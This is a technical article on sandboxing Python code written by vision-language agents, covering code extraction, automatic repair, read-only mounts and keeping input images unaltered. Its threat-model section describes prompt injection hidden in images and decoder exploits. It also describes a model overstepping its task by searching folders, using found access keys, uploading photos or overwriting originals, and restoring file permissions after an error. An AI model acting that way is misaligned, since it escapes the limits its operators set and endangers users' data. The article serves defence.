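# Sandboxed execution of image-analysis code written by vision models, with read-only access to the input image

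## How vision agents come to run their own code

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. Some of these models answer a question about a picture by first writing a short Python program, for instance to crop a corner of the picture and enlarge it. A vision agent is such a model in a loop that lets it run code on an image and see the result before it answers. The model itself can only write the code. The host, an ordinary program that calls the model, extracts the code from the reply, runs it in a sandbox and returns the results. A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can read, change, contact or consume. The sandbox here gives the code read-only access to the input image, so the code can read the picture but cannot change the stored original.

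### Why code, when the model already has the picture

Some services shrink images before a vision model receives them, which can make small text hard to read. For example, a model might be asked for the price on a small tag on a lower shelf in a shop photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels. If the tag covers 160 by 80 pixels, with digits 24 pixels tall, the price is easy to read at full size. According to OpenAI's image guide for developers, the service fits an image for the older model GPT-4.1 into a square of 2048 by 2048 pixels, then reduces the shorter side to 768. This shrinks the photograph to 1024 by 768, the tag to about 41 by 20, and the digits to six pixels tall, at which size a 3 and an 8 look much alike. Many Claude models have a similar limit. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to image input, the standard tier shrinks a photograph of the same proportions to 1269 by 952 pixels,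 and Anthropic warns that resizing may make text less legible.

Newer models have a looser limit. By the published rules, Claude models from version 4.7 on would take the shop photograph at roughly 2200 by 1660, and GPT-6 Astra keeps it at full size by default. At full size, the photograph uses about 14,100 input tokens (the units in which services measure and bill text and images), compared with 765 for the reduced version on GPT-4.1. Some weaknesses remain even at full size. OpenAI still lists approximate counts, rotated text and precise localization among the limitations of its vision models, and Anthropic also cautions about counts and coordinates.

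Vision agents also run code to count and measure. A program that works on the pixel grid can count the pixels of one colour, or measure the distance between two edges, and return the same number every time. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names colour filtering and connected-component analysis (grouping touching pixels into objects) as operations that code executes exactly. An exact computation can still give a wrong answer, for example when a badly chosen colour threshold makes the program count the wrong pixels. Luo and colleagues also found that some of the programs in their tests just output a hard-coded answer that the model had already reached.

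### The loop, once through

The host sends the model the photograph and the question, with instructions on where the image file lies and how to mark code in a reply. In the reduced picture the model locates a pale rectangle near the point (696, 484) but cannot make out the digits. It replies with a program:

```
from PIL import Image
photo = Image.open("/input/shop.jpg")
tag = photo.crop((2600, 1820, 2840, 1960))
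tag.resize((960, 560)).save("/scratch/tag.png")
```

The coordinates in the program refer to the original image, which is about 3.9 times as wide and as tall as the reduced picture, so the model needs to know the original size to place the box. *PyVision* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent framework, includes the image's resolution in the instructions to help with cropping. Anthropic publishes the code that computes the exact size to which Claude shrinks an image, so that developers can convert coordinates themselves.

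The host runs the program in the sandbox and collects tag.png, which is an artifact, meaning a file or figure that the code produces. The code may write files only in the scratch directory, which holds the artifact and which the host deletes when the task ends. Enlarging the crop fourfold added no detail, but the digits now reach the model 96 pixels tall, because at 960 by 560 pixels the crop is small enough that GPT-4.1's rules do not resize it. The host adds the crop to the conversation, and the model reads 3.49 and answers.

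If the box had missed the tag, the model would have written another program with a different box. Zhao and colleagues show this happening with a street scene in which the model had to identify a business from a small advertising board. The model needed three rounds of cropping to isolate the board, read the word "YOGA" and name a yoga studio.

### From fixed tools to free Python

Language models wrote programs to analyze images before the loop was introduced. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 wrote a short program from a question and a few worked examples, without access to the image. Each line called one of 20 modules, such as a face detector, a crop or a counter, and a purpose-built interpreter ran the lines in order. A program could do only what the modules offered. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) removed that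 restriction. Its code generator, Codex, was given a description of a set of vision functions and wrote unrestricted Python around them, with loops, conditions and the standard Python modules. The programs needed no special interpreter, since execution was "a simple Python call". This made them much more flexible, but it also meant that a generated program could in principle do anything Python can do on a machine.

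Both systems wrote one program per question and took its output as the result. Taking a second look at the image came into wide use with the models o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 2025) described how the models crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture while reasoning, without separate specialized vision models. In one example, o3 loads a photograph of a notebook from a file path, detects that the writing is upside down, rotates the picture and crops the lower part to read it.

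OpenAI disclosed little about how its system worked, and PyVision was partly an attempt to study the same behaviour openly. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet only Python and its usual imaging libraries, ran the code in a process separate from the main program, and returned text and figures to the model after every turn. The models wrote code to crop images and adjust contrast, but also to detect edges, compute histograms and, for a spot-the-difference puzzle, subtract one half of the picture from the other. Some of the differences the model then listed for the puzzle were wrong.

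Commercial services now offer the loop as a setting. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes a "Think, Act, Observe" cycle in which Google's model writes Python, runs it and receives the changed picture. In one example, the model draws a numbered box on each finger of a hand before counting them. Google's developer guide to the feature, *Code execution*, says the model crops without being asked when a detail such as a distant gauge is too small. Google's *Agentic vision*, which covers its models for robots, also describes measuring the fluid in a container and reading the markings on a circuit board. OpenAI offers the same loop through its Code Interpreter tool, though its *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* advises developers to omit tools when a single pass is enough.

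### Whether it helps

Doshi gives Google's own figure for the improvement from code execution, 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large photographs, but it compared o3 and o4-mini with earlier models, so it is hard to separate the effect of better tools from that of better training. PyVision compared each model with and without code execution. GPT-4.1 gained 7.8 points on V\*, and Claude 4.0 Sonnet went from 48.1% to 79.2% on a set of simple geometric puzzles that vision models tend to fail. Luo and colleagues also report high scores for coding agents (0.923 for the best, against 0.670 for the best video-generating model), but they did not run the same model without code, so their results don't show whether the code made the difference.

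A broader comparison comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-in-Sandbox*. They ran four models on 6,350 examples from seven benchmarks in three settings: a direct answer; a plain sandbox, in which every picture that the code produces stays in the conversation; and their full method, which adds a register of those pictures from which the model picks what to see again. The averages, in per cent correct, were:

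| Model | Direct answer | Plain sandbox | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.81 | 64.95 | 67.47 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.11 | 78.41 | 79.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.99 | 76.79 | 78.08 |
| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct | 48.50 | 56.79 | 58.11 |

Plain sandbox access raised the average for three models and lowered it for GPT-4.1-mini. In all three models that improved, about two thirds or more of the additional correct answers came from the two mathematics benchmarks, where code can do the calculations. Access helped much less with finding small details, as in the price-tag case. On HRBench-4K, a benchmark of high-resolution photographs, every model's score changed by less than one point. On V\*, GPT-4.1-mini's score stayed the same, Gemini's rose by two points, and those of the two smaller models fell by more than five points each, although five points is only about ten of the 191 questions.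 These V\* results differ from PyVision's gain on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models and instructions, and either could explain the discrepancy.

With Qwen3.5-9B, even the full method turned 411 right answers into wrong ones, while correcting 734 of the 1,715 errors the model made when answering directly. Yang and colleagues link the model's losses on one benchmark of everyday scenes to long runs with many images, on questions it could often have answered at a glance. OpenAI had listed the same weakness for o3, which could perform unnecessary image operations and misread images even after cropping them correctly. Both sandbox settings also used roughly ten times as many tokens as a direct answer. None of the four models is a current flagship, so the figures may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or its rivals.

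Some of the benefit may not require models to write their own code. Anthropic describes a fixed zoom tool that takes the coordinates of a region, crops it from the full-resolution original and returns it magnified. The company reports that the tool more than doubles accuracy on a chart-reading benchmark. In PyVision, too, crops made up over 83% of the tools that the models wrote for V\*. A host that only needs to read price tags could offer such a tool and run no model-written code. Letting models write arbitrary Python is worth the risk for tasks that nobody foresaw when choosing the tools, such as measuring a liquid or subtracting one picture from another.

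### Three sources of harm

That risk can come from faulty code, hostile input, or a model that acts beyond its task. All three threaten much the same things, but what is most at risk depends on the source.

Faulty code can do damage even when nobody intends harm. If the program above saved the enlarged crop under the name of the photograph, the original would be gone, and every later crop in the task would come from a picture of a price tag. A change beyond the requested result, like this one, is a side effect. A program can also delete other files when it cleans up, or leak secrets, such as the access key the host uses to call the model, when it prints all its settings to find an error. Enlarging the whole photograph tenfold in each direction would produce 1.2 billion pixels, or about 3.6 gigabytes at three bytes each, which can stall the host and other users' jobs on a machine without limits.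 Yang and colleagues recorded a failed tool call in only 10 of 1,260 runs, and no run exceeded its memory limit. However, their count would not include a program that overwrites the photograph, because it finishes without an error.

Whoever made or altered an image can use it to attack the system. A shop photograph, for example, may come from a customer or a website. Its maker can craft the file to exploit a flaw in the image decoder, the library code that turns a compressed file into pixels, or can place text in the scene that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The targets are secrets and other files the code can reach and, if the attack escapes the sandbox, the host and its other users' data. The image itself is of little interest to the attacker, who supplied it.

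In the remaining case, the code works as written and the picture is harmless, but the model does more than the question requires. It might search neighbouring folders for the shop's price list, use an access key it finds there, or upload the photograph to an outside service that can identify the product. It might also replace the original with an annotated copy because that seems useful. The immediate risk is to other files, secrets and the original image, but the host and other users are also at risk if the model starts changing the machine to get its work done. Luo and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. Their agents had network access for calling the model and installing packages, but the test rules forbade image and video generators. The researchers audited every event log and every program they had kept, and confirmed that the agents had obeyed. An audit is enough for a benchmark,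 because researchers can discard a run that broke the rules, but it cannot undo the leak of an access key.

How well a defence works also depends on the source of the harm. Faulty code is not designed to evade checks, so even a crude rule against writing to the photograph's path will catch many mistakes. An attacker can study the rule and find a way around it, and a model working towards an answer may try another method when the first one fails.

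## Extracting and repairing the code

A model's reply mixes explanation, code and sometimes a final answer, so the host has to pick out the part to run. The program crashes if the host extracts too little, and extracting too much may run text that was not meant to be run. Hosts use three conventions for finding the code, which differ in how much guesswork they require.

### Tags, fences and typed parts

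To make parsing reliable, Zhao and colleagues instruct the model in PyVision to wrap each program in code tags, which are labels in angle brackets that open and close the block. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention for an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its host runs only blocks that the model has closed.

Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation, marks code with a fence, which is a line of three backticks above and below it. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026), a benchmark where models write Python to redraw a picture, relies on fences. The weakness of a fence is that it marks any code, including examples meant only for display. *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two conventions. Its agent, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes a fenced block inside code tags, so the host has to find the tags and then strip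 the fence.

Google's Gemini service returns a reply as a list of typed parts (text, executable code, or the result of execution), so a program doesn't have to search through prose to find the code. Google now also documents a newer format in which the code arrives as a typed step, though *Eksekusi kode*, the Indonesian edition of the guide, still shows the older parts. Because Google runs the code on its own machines, a developer's program that misreads the format will display or log the wrong text but won't execute it.

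### A short extraction routine

For an agent that uses tags and runs one program per turn, five steps are enough:

1. Stop the model at the first closing code tag and ignore anything after it.
2. Look for an opening tag. If the reply has none, treat the reply as the answer.
3. If the block has an opening tag but no closing tag, run nothing and tell the model that its code was incomplete.
4. Remove a fence just inside the tags, if there is one.
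5. Parse the code into a syntax tree, the structured form that Python builds before it runs a program. If parsing fails, or the block holds only comments, return an error to the model.

The first step is needed because a model can keep writing after its code and invent the result. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they trained their model on complete transcripts, including the sandbox output. The model tended to predict the output itself, and it scored 72.7% on V\*, down from 76.4% before this training. When they left the sandbox output out of what the model learned to write, the score rose to 78.5%.

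An unclosed code block usually means the reply hit its length limit. The truncated code can still be valid Python. If the price-tag program from the previous section broke off after its third line, it would parse and run without an error, but it would not save the crop.

Replies with several code blocks are harder to handle. Vision2Code removes the model's reasoning and takes the last fenced block. This works well when the model writes a draft and then a corrected version, but much less well when it spreads one program over several blocks. Zhang and colleagues saw their model import a package in the first segment and rely on it in later ones, so the last segment alone would crash. Running all the blocks in order would fix that, but would also run any abandoned draft. Stopping generation at the first closing tag avoids having to choose which blocks to run, because the model receives each program's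 result before it writes the next one.

Deleting the reasoning also removes code that the model only quotes while it thinks. But Thyme instructs its model to put code inside the reasoning, so Vision2Code's rule would delete every program that Thyme writes. Vision2Code also treats a reply without fences as entirely code. This works in the benchmark, where the model is told to return only code, but in a vision agent it would send an ordinary answer to the Python interpreter.

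A model's reply may contain code copied from the picture. If a user photographs a page of a programming textbook and asks what the program prints, the model may copy the program into a fenced block to discuss it, and a host that runs every fenced block would run the textbook's code. Tags and typed parts help if the model reserves them for its own programs. But they can't show whether the model wrote a line itself or copied it from the picture, which matters more when someone has hidden instructions in the picture.

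### What Thyme repairs

Zhang and colleagues found that models of about seven billion parameters often write code that is nearly right but has uneven indentation, a crop box that runs past the edge of the image, or an undefined variable. Their sandbox corrects some of these errors automatically.

It first runs the code through autopep8, a separate Python package that reformats code to the language's standard style guide. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or condition. A formatter can make uneven indentation regular, but it cannot determine whether a line that starts at the margin should be inside the loop above.

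Next, the sandbox parses the code and searches the syntax tree for tuples, which are fixed lists of values such as the four numbers of a crop box. If the variable's name contains "box" or "coord", the sandbox assumes that the numbers are crop coordinates and clamps them, meaning that it moves any number outside the image to the nearest edge. In the shop photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels, a model might write:

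```
crop_box = (3900, 2800, 4200, 3100)
corner = photo.crop(crop_box)
```

The numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges. Clamping limits the horizontal values to 0–4000 and the vertical values to 0–3000, so the box becomes (3900, 2800, 4000, 3000). The clamped box is 100 by 200 pixels, which is 22% of the area of the model's original 300 by 300 box.

The search depends on which variable names the model chooses. The price-tag program passes its coordinates to the crop function without storing them in a variable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, in which their agent reads a street sign, the model stores the coordinates as x1, y1, x2 and y2. Under the rule as they describe it, the sandbox would change neither program.

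The sandbox also sets some variables in advance, such as the path of the input image, and imports common packages such as the image library OpenCV, so a program that omits these lines can still run. CodeV's sandbox does the same and also loads the image into a variable. This repair is fairly safe when there is only one input image, because the missing path has only one sensible value, but a preset path could silently select the wrong image when there are several.

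After the run, Thyme looks for the result in new variables with names such as "processed_path", so it can return a crop even if the program doesn't print where it saved the file. It would not find the enlarged price tag, because that program writes its output path directly into the save command instead of storing it in a variable.

The last repair carries variables and imports over from earlier code, so a second program can use a package that only the first one imported. PyVision also keeps its variables from turn to turn. This reuse can also hide a mistake. If the second program misspells the name of its new crop and the misspelling matches the name of an old crop, it will process the old crop without an error.

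### Whether the repaired program means the same

Zhang and colleagues say that their sandbox makes code more usable "without altering its semantic intent". This is plausible for adding a missing import, but less so for clamping the box, whose centre, at (4050, 2950), lies outside the photograph. If the model centred the box on an object, it had the wrong location, and moving the edges cannot correct that. The repaired program will return a narrow strip from the corner of the shop, which looks like a successful crop.

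The clamp is also not needed to prevent a crash here, because Pillow, the image library in the example, accepts the original box and fills the part beyond the edge with black. Without the clamp, the model would receive a mostly black square, a strong hint that the box was misplaced. The clamp removes that hint and can also distort the picture. If the next line enlarges the crop to 900 by 900 pixels, the original square grows threefold in both directions, but the clamped strip grows ninefold in width and only four and a half times in height. Any digits in the strip come out twice as wide as they should be for their height.

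Clamping is more useful with OpenCV, which stores images as arrays. A negative array index counts back from the far end, so a box that starts 20 pixels to the left of the image usually selects nothing, and the next operation fails. Moving the left edge to zero returns nearly all of the requested region, but it also shifts the crop's origin by 20 pixels. A program that measures a position inside the crop and adds the old left edge will be off by that amount.

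The rule can even break a correct program. Suppose the model doubles the photograph to 8000 by 6000 pixels and then crops the price tag with a box of (5200, 3640, 5680, 3920). The box is right for the enlarged picture, but Thyme's rule fits boxes to the boundaries of the input image, so every corner of the box moves to that image's bottom right corner and the crop is empty.

Zhang and colleagues do not mention telling the model when its box has been adjusted. They want to relieve a small model of trivial details, and when a box overshoots by two or three pixels, not telling it does little harm. In the shop example, the host should report the change, since it discards more than three quarters of the requested area. A one-line message could say that the box ran 200 pixels past the right edge and 100 past the bottom, and that the host cut it to (3900, 2800, 4000, 3000). If a box keeps no pixels,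 or its centre lies outside the image, an error is more useful than a repair because the model then has to look again.

### Temperature 0 for code

Thyme also tries to prevent errors while the model is writing. A language model picks each token from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. During reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on questions and receives rewards for good answers, Zhang and colleagues use temperature 1.0 for the reasoning and 0 from the opening code tag until the code is complete.

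They made the switch because variety helps reasoning but mostly doesn't help code. A program to crop an image follows a predictable order, and a single stray space in a variable name can make the whole program fail. They report that the switch kept many practice runs from using up their turns on broken code. It also kept the model from no longer writing code at all, which tended to happen when most of its programs failed. They give no failure rates with and without the switch, so the size of the effect is unknown.

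Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the errors caused by random sampling. If the most likely program calls a function that does not exist, the model will write that call every time. Periasami and colleagues ran their local Qwen models in the equivalent mode. Qwen3.5-9B, presumably one of them, still failed to produce a picture in a quarter of its attempts.

### Returning errors for another attempt

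When a program fails, CodeV's sandbox catches the exception (Python's error report) and returns the message to the model, which can revise the code or continue without it. For example, if a program uses Pillow without importing it, the model receives an error that the name "Image" is not defined and can add the missing line. A program also returns an error if it times out or if Thyme's scan for dangerous operations blocks it. According to Google's documentation, its model can try up to five times to regenerate code after an error.

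At temperature 0, the host must include the error message when it asks for a second attempt, because the same conversation would produce the same program again. The message also has to match the code the model wrote. If the host has added imports at the top, an error that Python reports on line 9 may come from the model's line 6, so the host should correct the number or show the model the repaired program.

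Some models repeat a mistake even after seeing the error message. Zhang and colleagues describe runs that got stuck repeating the same error. During training, they cap the number of turns and halt a reply once repeated fragments make up more than half of it. A deployed host also needs a cap on turns, since every failed attempt makes the conversation longer and more expensive.

Retries only help when the code raises an error, and cropping the wrong shelf doesn't raise one. Hou and colleagues tested two earlier agents that crop images, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V\*, and had GPT-4o judge whether the crops showed the object in question. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that showed the object. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained only on single-round examples would answer from a bad crop without trying another. They added training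 examples in which the first box is wrong and the model explains and corrects the mistake.

### How often programs fail

Zhao and colleagues say that code from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet rarely crashes, but they don't give a rate. Failed tool calls were also rare in Yang and colleagues' runs. The most detailed figures come from Vision2Code, which ran 539 programs from each of nine models, or from the same model with and without reasoning. It made no repairs to the content of the code and allowed no second attempt:

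| Model | Produced a picture | Failures | Syntax errors or cut-off code | Wrong library calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.1% | 134 | 45 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 87.9% | 65 | 14 | 16 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.5% | 62 | 13 | 21 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 92.2% | 42 | 2 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6% | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning | 98.9% | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| All nine | 89.7% | 502 | 93 | 159 |

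A vision agent should fail less often than this, because cropping a price tag takes a shorter program than redrawing a chart or a circuit. The breakdown is still useful for deciding what to repair. Syntax errors and cut-off code account for 93 of the 502 failures, and almost half of these came from the smallest Qwen model. A formatter could fix only some of them, since it cannot supply the missing end of a program. The count may also include extraction mistakes, because a line of prose left in the code causes a syntax error. Wrong library calls, such as invented functions or invalid arguments, are more common. None of Thyme's repairs addresses them, but the error message usually identifies the faulty call, so they are good candidates for a second attempt.

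## Giving the code the image without letting it change the original

Once the host has a program that parses, it has to give the program access to the image. The price-tag program opens "/input/shop.jpg", and by the time it crops the tag, the shop photograph exists in several forms. The stored original is the user's uploaded file, which the host keeps. The visible file is the one the program opens at "/input/shop.jpg", which may be the original or a copy. The decoded pixels are the data Pillow holds in memory after decompressing the file, about 36 megabytes for a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels.

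"The image" can mean the stored original, the file visible to the code, or the pixels loaded into memory, and damage to each has different consequences. Damage to the stored original is permanent and affects every later task that uses the photograph. If the visible file is a copy, damage to it lasts until the task ends. A change to the pixels in memory lasts as long as the Python process keeps them. This can also be the whole task, because many vision agents run their code in a session, a Python process that keeps variables and imports from one piece of code to the next.

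None of these changes affects the picture the host first sent to the model. After a faulty program runs, the model may still have a picture of the shop in its conversation while its code measures something else.

### A private copy

The simplest protection is to copy the image into a temporary folder for the task and let the code work on the copy. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a vision agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each run has its own working directory, which holds the input images and which other runs cannot access. This separation matters in training as well as in use. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question eight times, and if all eight attempts shared one file, an attempt that saved over it could spoil the image for the other seven.

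The copy needs its own data on disk. A symbolic or hard link gives a file a second name without duplicating its contents, so a program that writes through the link changes the original.

A private copy protects the stored original, but a program that overwrites the copy can still affect later steps in the same task. In the examples that Song and colleagues publish, each program opens "input_image.jpg" again, so if one saved a crop under that name, every later program would read the crop. Song and colleagues describe no write protection for the copy.

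*S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, also runs each task in its own session and destroys the session when the task ends. Yang and colleagues separate tasks with Docker, which runs programs in containers. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's operating-system kernel. Their register of earlier pictures gives each one a stable identifier that points to a file. Unless the file is write-protected, a program can overwrite it, and the same identifier will then return a different picture.

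### Why removing write permission is not enough

On Linux, every file has an owner and permissions that determine who may read it and who may write to it. A host can remove write permission from the photograph. If the price-tag program then tries to save its crop over the photograph, Python normally reports a permission error and the file stays unchanged. This prevents the most likely accident, but it fails in several common setups.

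If the code runs under the user account that owns the image file, it can restore write permission with one more line of Python, because a file's owner can always change its permissions. Faulty code is unlikely to contain that line, but a model that has just received a permission error might well add it.

The folder's permissions matter as much as the file's. Linux treats deleting or renaming a file as a change to the folder that lists it, so a program with write access to the folder can delete a read-only photograph and replace it with a new file of the same name. This can also happen by accident, because some programs save a file by writing a temporary one and then renaming it over the old one.

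Finally, the administrator account, called root, can ignore these permissions. This matters because Docker runs a container's processes as root by default.

File permissions protect the photograph if a different account owns both it and its folder, and the code's account can only read them. The host also has to protect the folders above, since a program that can rename "/input" can put another folder in its place. This setup takes care, because one wrong owner can remove the protection.

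### Read-only mounts

A Docker bind mount makes a file or folder on the host appear inside the container without copying it. According to Docker's guide *Bind mounts*, these mounts are writable by default, so a process in the container can change or delete host files through them, including important system files. If a host mounts its upload folder with the default settings, the model's code can therefore edit the stored originals.

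The "readonly" option prevents the container from writing to the mount. For the shop photograph, the host could start the container with these two options:

```
--mount type=bind,src=/jobs/41/input,dst=/input,readonly
--mount type=bind,src=/jobs/41/scratch,dst=/scratch
```

The code can now read "/input/shop.jpg" and save its crop in the scratch directory. The kernel rejects any attempt to write to the photograph, delete it, rename it or change its permissions. This holds even if the code runs as the file's owner or as root, as long as the container lacks the privilege to change its own mounts.

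A read-only mount blocks only writes made through that mount. If the host had mounted all of "/jobs/41" as the scratch directory, the same photograph would also appear at "/scratch/input/shop.jpg", where the code could overwrite it. The mount also doesn't stop programs on the host from changing the original. If a clean-up job on the host shrinks the photograph halfway through the task, the code in the container will read the smaller version.

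Input folders that contain other mounts, such as a network drive with older photographs, need more care. According to a note on recursive mounts in Docker's engine documentation, a bind mount includes these inner mounts by default, and for a read-only mount Docker makes only a best-effort attempt to make them read-only too. This requires Linux kernel 5.12 or later, according to Docker's documentation for the mount option. On an older kernel, the default setting leaves the inner mounts writable if they were writable before. A stricter setting makes Docker raise an error instead of starting the container if it can't make them read-only. A host can also avoid the problem by mounting a plain folder that contains only the task's images.

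A read-only mount makes the sandbox slightly less convenient, because programs often try to save a crop next to the original image, and the failed write uses up a turn. The host can prevent most of these failures by starting the code in the scratch directory and naming that directory in the instructions. The sandbox that Hou and colleagues built for CodeV already adjusts working directories and relative paths before it runs a program, and a host could use the same step to direct saved files to the scratch directory.

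*MuninAI* (2026), a general-purpose agent framework that research groups run on their own machines, goes further and makes the container's whole filesystem read-only except for one scratch directory. It was not built for questions about images, but the same setup would suit a vision agent if the host keeps the input image out of the scratch directory, where the code could change it.

A host can copy the photograph into a folder for the task and mount that folder read-only. Then, if someone misconfigures the mount, the code can damage only the copy. Copying a photograph of a few megabytes takes almost no time or disk space, but for a microscope slide or satellite image of several gigabytes, mounting the original directly may be worth the extra risk.

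### Variables and strings instead of files

Many vision agents do not ask the model to open a file. Zhao and colleagues' PyVision, for example, loads the first input image as a Pillow image object in a variable called "image_clue_0" before the model's code starts. It also passes data between the host and the running code as structured variables, to avoid depending directly on the host's file system.

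Code that receives the image as a variable has less need to access the image file, but it may still be able to. PyVision runs the code in a separate process, which would normally have the same file access as the program that started it, so the code can open and overwrite any file the host can unless the host restricts that access.

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method called AXPO, describes a session that starts with the images in two lists, as Pillow objects in "_pil_images" and as file paths in "_images". When the model uses a separate zoom tool, the host adds the enlarged crop to both lists and tells the model its position. The model's code can change the lists as well as the images. If it removes the first image from "_pil_images", every later image moves up one place, and the positions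 the model knows from earlier messages are wrong.

Kang and colleagues tell the model in the system prompt that it may not write files to disk. They adapted the prompt from *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which has the same rule. Such a rule probably reduces the number of accidental writes, but it does not block any. PyVision's system prompt includes a similar instruction not to use PIL, the import name for Pillow, yet one of its published example programs, which rotates an upside-down picture, begins by importing it. The import did no harm there, but a model could ignore a rule against writing files just as easily.

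When a program opens an image file with Pillow, the library at first reads only enough to identify the format and size, and decodes the pixels when something needs them. If the host preloads the photograph by opening it without decoding it, the variable still depends on the file, and a program that overwrites the file before using the variable could corrupt both. The host can avoid this by decoding the image before the model's code starts.

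*RVLM* (Mayumu, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a system for reading brain scans and chest X-rays, supplies images as text. Each entry in the session's "context_images" list holds either a web address or the image file in base64, an encoding that represents binary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 makes the data about a third larger, but Python does not allow a program to alter a string in place, so the code has to decode the string into a new image before it can draw on anything, and each decoding produces a new copy of the pixels.

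The list that holds the strings can still be changed, so a program can replace an entry with an annotated version. In RVLM this could have serious effects, because only the first message to the model contains the images. After that, the model's code calls functions that send selected images to a second model and return its description. If an annotated scan has replaced the original, the second model will describe the annotations too, and new messages to the main model don't include the scan for comparison. Using a web address instead of a string creates another problem, because the server can return a different image the next time the code requests it.

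### A red outline that stays in the picture

A read-only mount protects the file on disk. It has no effect on pixels that a program has already loaded into memory, because the program needs to write to its own memory to do anything at all. An example in the appendix to DeepEyesV2 shows how this can change a result. To illustrate how the model marks a region of interest, Hong and colleagues give a short program that draws a red rectangle directly on "image_1", the preloaded input. Its central lines amount to this:

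```
draw = ImageDraw.Draw(image_1)
draw.rectangle((50, 50, 300, 200), outline=(255, 0, 0), width=8)
```

Pillow includes both end points of the box, so the rectangle is 251 pixels wide and 151 high. It draws the line inwards, which leaves an area of 235 by 135 pixels untouched. The outline therefore covers 251 × 151 − 235 × 135 = 6,176 pixels. If code in the same session later counts the pure red pixels in "image_1", the count will be 6,176 higher than it would have been for the original, provided the box lies inside a colour image and none of those pixels was already pure red.

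In the shop photograph, 6,176 pixels are only about 0.05% of the picture, but they equal almost half the area of the price tag, which covers 12,800 pixels. If the tag were pure red, a program that measured it by counting red pixels would return 18,976. A program that counted red objects would find one too many, and neither program would raise an error.

This happens only if the host doesn't reload the image between turns. The system prompt for DeepEyesV2 doesn't mention a reload. According to the prompt, all code runs in the same notebook process, variables persist after a program ends, and the model can use "image_1" without reading the file again. This implies that the outline stays, but a host could still replace the variable before each program without mentioning it in the prompt.

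Most image operations leave the original unchanged. Pillow's functions for cropping, rotating and resizing return a new image, and the examples of cropping and brightening in the same appendix work this way. Drawing and pasting change the existing image, and so does Pillow's thumbnail function, which shrinks it. If a program calls the thumbnail function on "image_1" to get a quick overview, every crop box that the model later works out for the full-size photograph will be wrong for the smaller image.

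The choice of drawing library also affects whether the original changes. PyVision's prompt directs the model to matplotlib, a plotting library that draws marks over the picture in a figure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model counts people in red shirts by putting a numbered yellow circle on each. The model receives the figure with the circles, while the pixels of the input image stay the same.

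CodeDance avoids the problem in another way. In an example that asks whether a person in a striped shirt is to the left of a woman who is drinking, the first program loads the image from its file and draws dots on it with OpenCV. The next program reopens the file to make a crop, so the crop has no dots. This works only because the model wrote the line that reopens the file. CodeDance also keeps variables between turns, so a program that reused the earlier variable would get the dots too.

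### Keeping the input clean between turns

The most dependable remedy is for the host to load the image again before every program. With a read-only mount, this takes one line:

```
image_1 = Image.open("/input/shop.jpg").convert("RGB")
```

The conversion also makes Pillow decode the pixels immediately. For the shop photograph, this takes a fraction of a second, much less time than the model needs to write a program. The host should load the image from the protected file, because the code could change a spare copy in another variable just as easily as it could change "image_1".

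Reloading the image replaces only the variable that the host set. Programs often give the image a second name, as in a PyVision example that begins with "img = image_clue_0". Both names then refer to the same pixels. If the program draws on "img", a reload gives "image_clue_0" a clean image, but "img" still has the marks. The host can clear all variables by starting a new Python process for each program, but this also deletes results that the model needs. Zhao and colleagues keep variables between turns so that the model can crop an image in one turn, filter the crop in the next and measure it in a third.

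The model may also need its marks to persist from one program to the next, for example when it counts objects by putting a dot on each one it has counted. The instructions should therefore say that the host resets the input before each program, and that the model should draw on a copy saved under a different name.

A host can also supply the pixels as a read-only array. NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, lets a program mark an array as non-writable, so that assigning new values to it raises an error. The error appears immediately, so the model can revise its code to work on a copy. But code can usually remove the mark as easily as the host set it, so the mark only protects against accidental changes. Pillow's image objects have no comparable lock. A host that switches from Pillow objects to arrays has to tell the model, because code that calls Pillow's crop function will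 fail on an array.

The host can detect changes to the image file by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the file's bytes. It computes a hash before the task and again after each program. If the two differ, the host restores the file and discards the results of the program that changed it. Saving a JPEG again usually changes the hash even if the picture looks the same. The file's hash does not detect changes to the decoded image in memory, such as a red outline drawn by a program. To detect those, the host would need to hash the decoded pixels inside the session, where hostile code could interfere with the check.

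Hashes are also useful after the task. Mayumu and colleagues want clinicians and auditors to be able to check how RVLM reached a finding, and state that the same inputs allow an identical replay of the analysis. An auditor can use a stored hash to confirm that the inputs are the same.

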